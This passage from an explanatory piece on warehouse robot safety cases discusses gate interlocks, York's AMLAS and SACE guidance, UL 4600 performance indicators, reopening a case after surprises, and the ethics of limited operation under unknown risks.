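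The strongest objection to this case is that people don't open gates independently of floods. When water starts pouring from the ceiling, a picker may run into the aisle to see what has happened or to get out of the spray. If that happened within 5 seconds in even 1 of every 20 bursts, the chance of an injury would be about 1 in 40, or 25 times the limit. The gate records can't show how often it would happen because they come almost entirely from dry days.

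A good reply is to add a lock to the gate that keeps people out until every robot in the aisle has stopped, while still letting anyone inside open the gate freely. Many machine guards already have locks that stay shut until the machinery has stopped. The claim would then no longer depend on guessing how people would behave in a flood. The team would have to test the lock with the power off and add lock failure to the table.

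The reply doesn't work everywhere. If the evacuation plan sends people through the aisle, a locked gate could trap them, so the site would need another measure, such as a permanent speed limit near the gate. The case also covers only water. If the pipe soaks a pallet of clay cat litter and the grip falls below 0.1, the braking tests no longer apply. A reviewer should expect a case to state limits like these and be suspicious if it doesn't state any.

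### York's guidance and UL 4600

The University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems has two main parts. AMLAS (2021) covers the learned component. It has six stages (scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment) and provides a pattern for the safety argument at each one. SACE (2022) covers the whole system in its surroundings, starting from the operating context described earlier. One of its eight stages deals with operation outside that context, so developers can't limit their safety argument to the conditions they designed for.

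Suppose the invented robots had a learned detector for wet floors. To follow AMLAS, its developer would have to, among other things, show that the training images include clear water on sealed concrete and test the finished model on images not used to develop it. To follow SACE, the team would also have to show what keeps people safe when the detector misses the water. The burst-main case mostly addresses this second requirement.

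UL 4600 is a US standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It is intended mainly for driverless road vehicles, although its title refers to autonomous products in general. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it lists many topics the case must address. It sets no pass mark, such as a number of accident-free hours. This makes it adaptable to a warehouse, but two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same robot.

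Its most useful idea for dealing with surprises is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the case. When the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody was hurt. The right-hand column of the burst-main table lists such indicators. Hodge and colleagues similarly want a system to keep checking its safety requirements in operation and log any violation that would invalidate the case.

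### When a surprise should reopen the case

Suppose a robot slips slightly in an aisle where no leak sensor detects water. It stops in time, and nobody notices until an engineer reads the log the next morning. The cause is a film of dried cat litter. Nobody was hurt, so injury figures would not show the slip, but it contradicts the assumption that a water alarm accompanies every slippery floor. Several safety arguments may depend on that assumption.

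The site should restrict the robots before it investigates, for example by limiting them to 1.27 m/s that same day in every aisle that holds the product. The engineers then look for other claims that rely on the same assumption, measure the grip on the film, and add powder residues to the tests. An independent reviewer approves the revised case before anyone lifts the limit. Zheng and colleagues likewise want field observations to change both the robot and its test scenarios throughout its working life. The Atlanta flood was a similar surprise for Waymo, because it contradicted the assumption that a warning arrives before the water.

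A team should review its safety case when an event contradicts something written in it or is of a kind that isn't on the list. The monitors in the earlier example raised 120 false alarms a day, and a team that reviewed the case after each one would soon stop reading the alarms. At the Good–Turing rate of 6.6 new kinds of event a year, the site would meet one about every eight weeks, which is manageable if somebody has time set aside for the review.

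### Can anyone justify approving a robot with unknown risks?

A serious argument against approving any robot whose risks are partly unknown is that the people exposed to it, mostly warehouse workers, can't meaningfully consent to a danger nobody can describe, while the operator gets most of the benefit. On this view, promising to learn from surprises means using the workers to find them. The injury record also supports caution, because 22 months without an injury can't rule out a rate of 1.6 a year.

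But this argument, applied consistently, would also rule out forklifts, new shelving and most other machinery, because nobody has a complete list of their hazards either. Without the robots, people would do the work with equipment that also injures people. Some knowledge also comes only from operating the robots, since no tester at the invented site would have thought of dried cat litter.

The alternative view is that limited operation is justifiable if the possible harm is bounded and the site's staff learn quickly. Both conditions need to be stricter than they sound. The bound on harm has to hold whatever the cause. A steel barrier and a low speed limit meet this requirement fairly well, but a learned model meant to recognise danger doesn't, because the surprise that creates the danger may also make the model fail.

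A site learns quickly if it has a fix in place before the next surprise. If it needs two weeks to investigate each new kind of event, there is about a 22% chance that another new kind will occur in that time. If it needs six months, it can expect about three more, and the first may well happen again. An operator who can't investigate faster should run fewer robots or keep people further away.

A robot can also learn by itself. In the design by Cai and colleagues, the learning controller trains on what the conventional controller does whenever the conventional one has to take over, so takeovers should become less frequent. But each update changes the robot, so the earlier tests and clean record describe a previous version. For a warehouse, it is safer to collect the experience during operation and have people test a new model before any robot uses it.

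The case for limited operation is stronger overall, provided that both conditions hold and the workers know what the site has and hasn't tested. The site could reasonably start with ten robots in one closed aisle at 0.5 m/s, and add robots or raise the speed only after it has dealt with each surprise so far. The workers' representatives should be able to halt the expansion, since the workers bear the risk of a mistake.

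This reasoning fails when a single event could be catastrophic. A low speed limit caps the harm from a collision but doesn't prevent or contain a fire that starts at a charger, and the fire at Andover destroyed the whole building. Lessons from such a fire would come too late for the people inside. If a site can't show that its fire protection would contain one, a small trial with slow robots is no safer in that respect than a full fleet in bad conditions, and the reviewer should refuse to let even one robot charge there.
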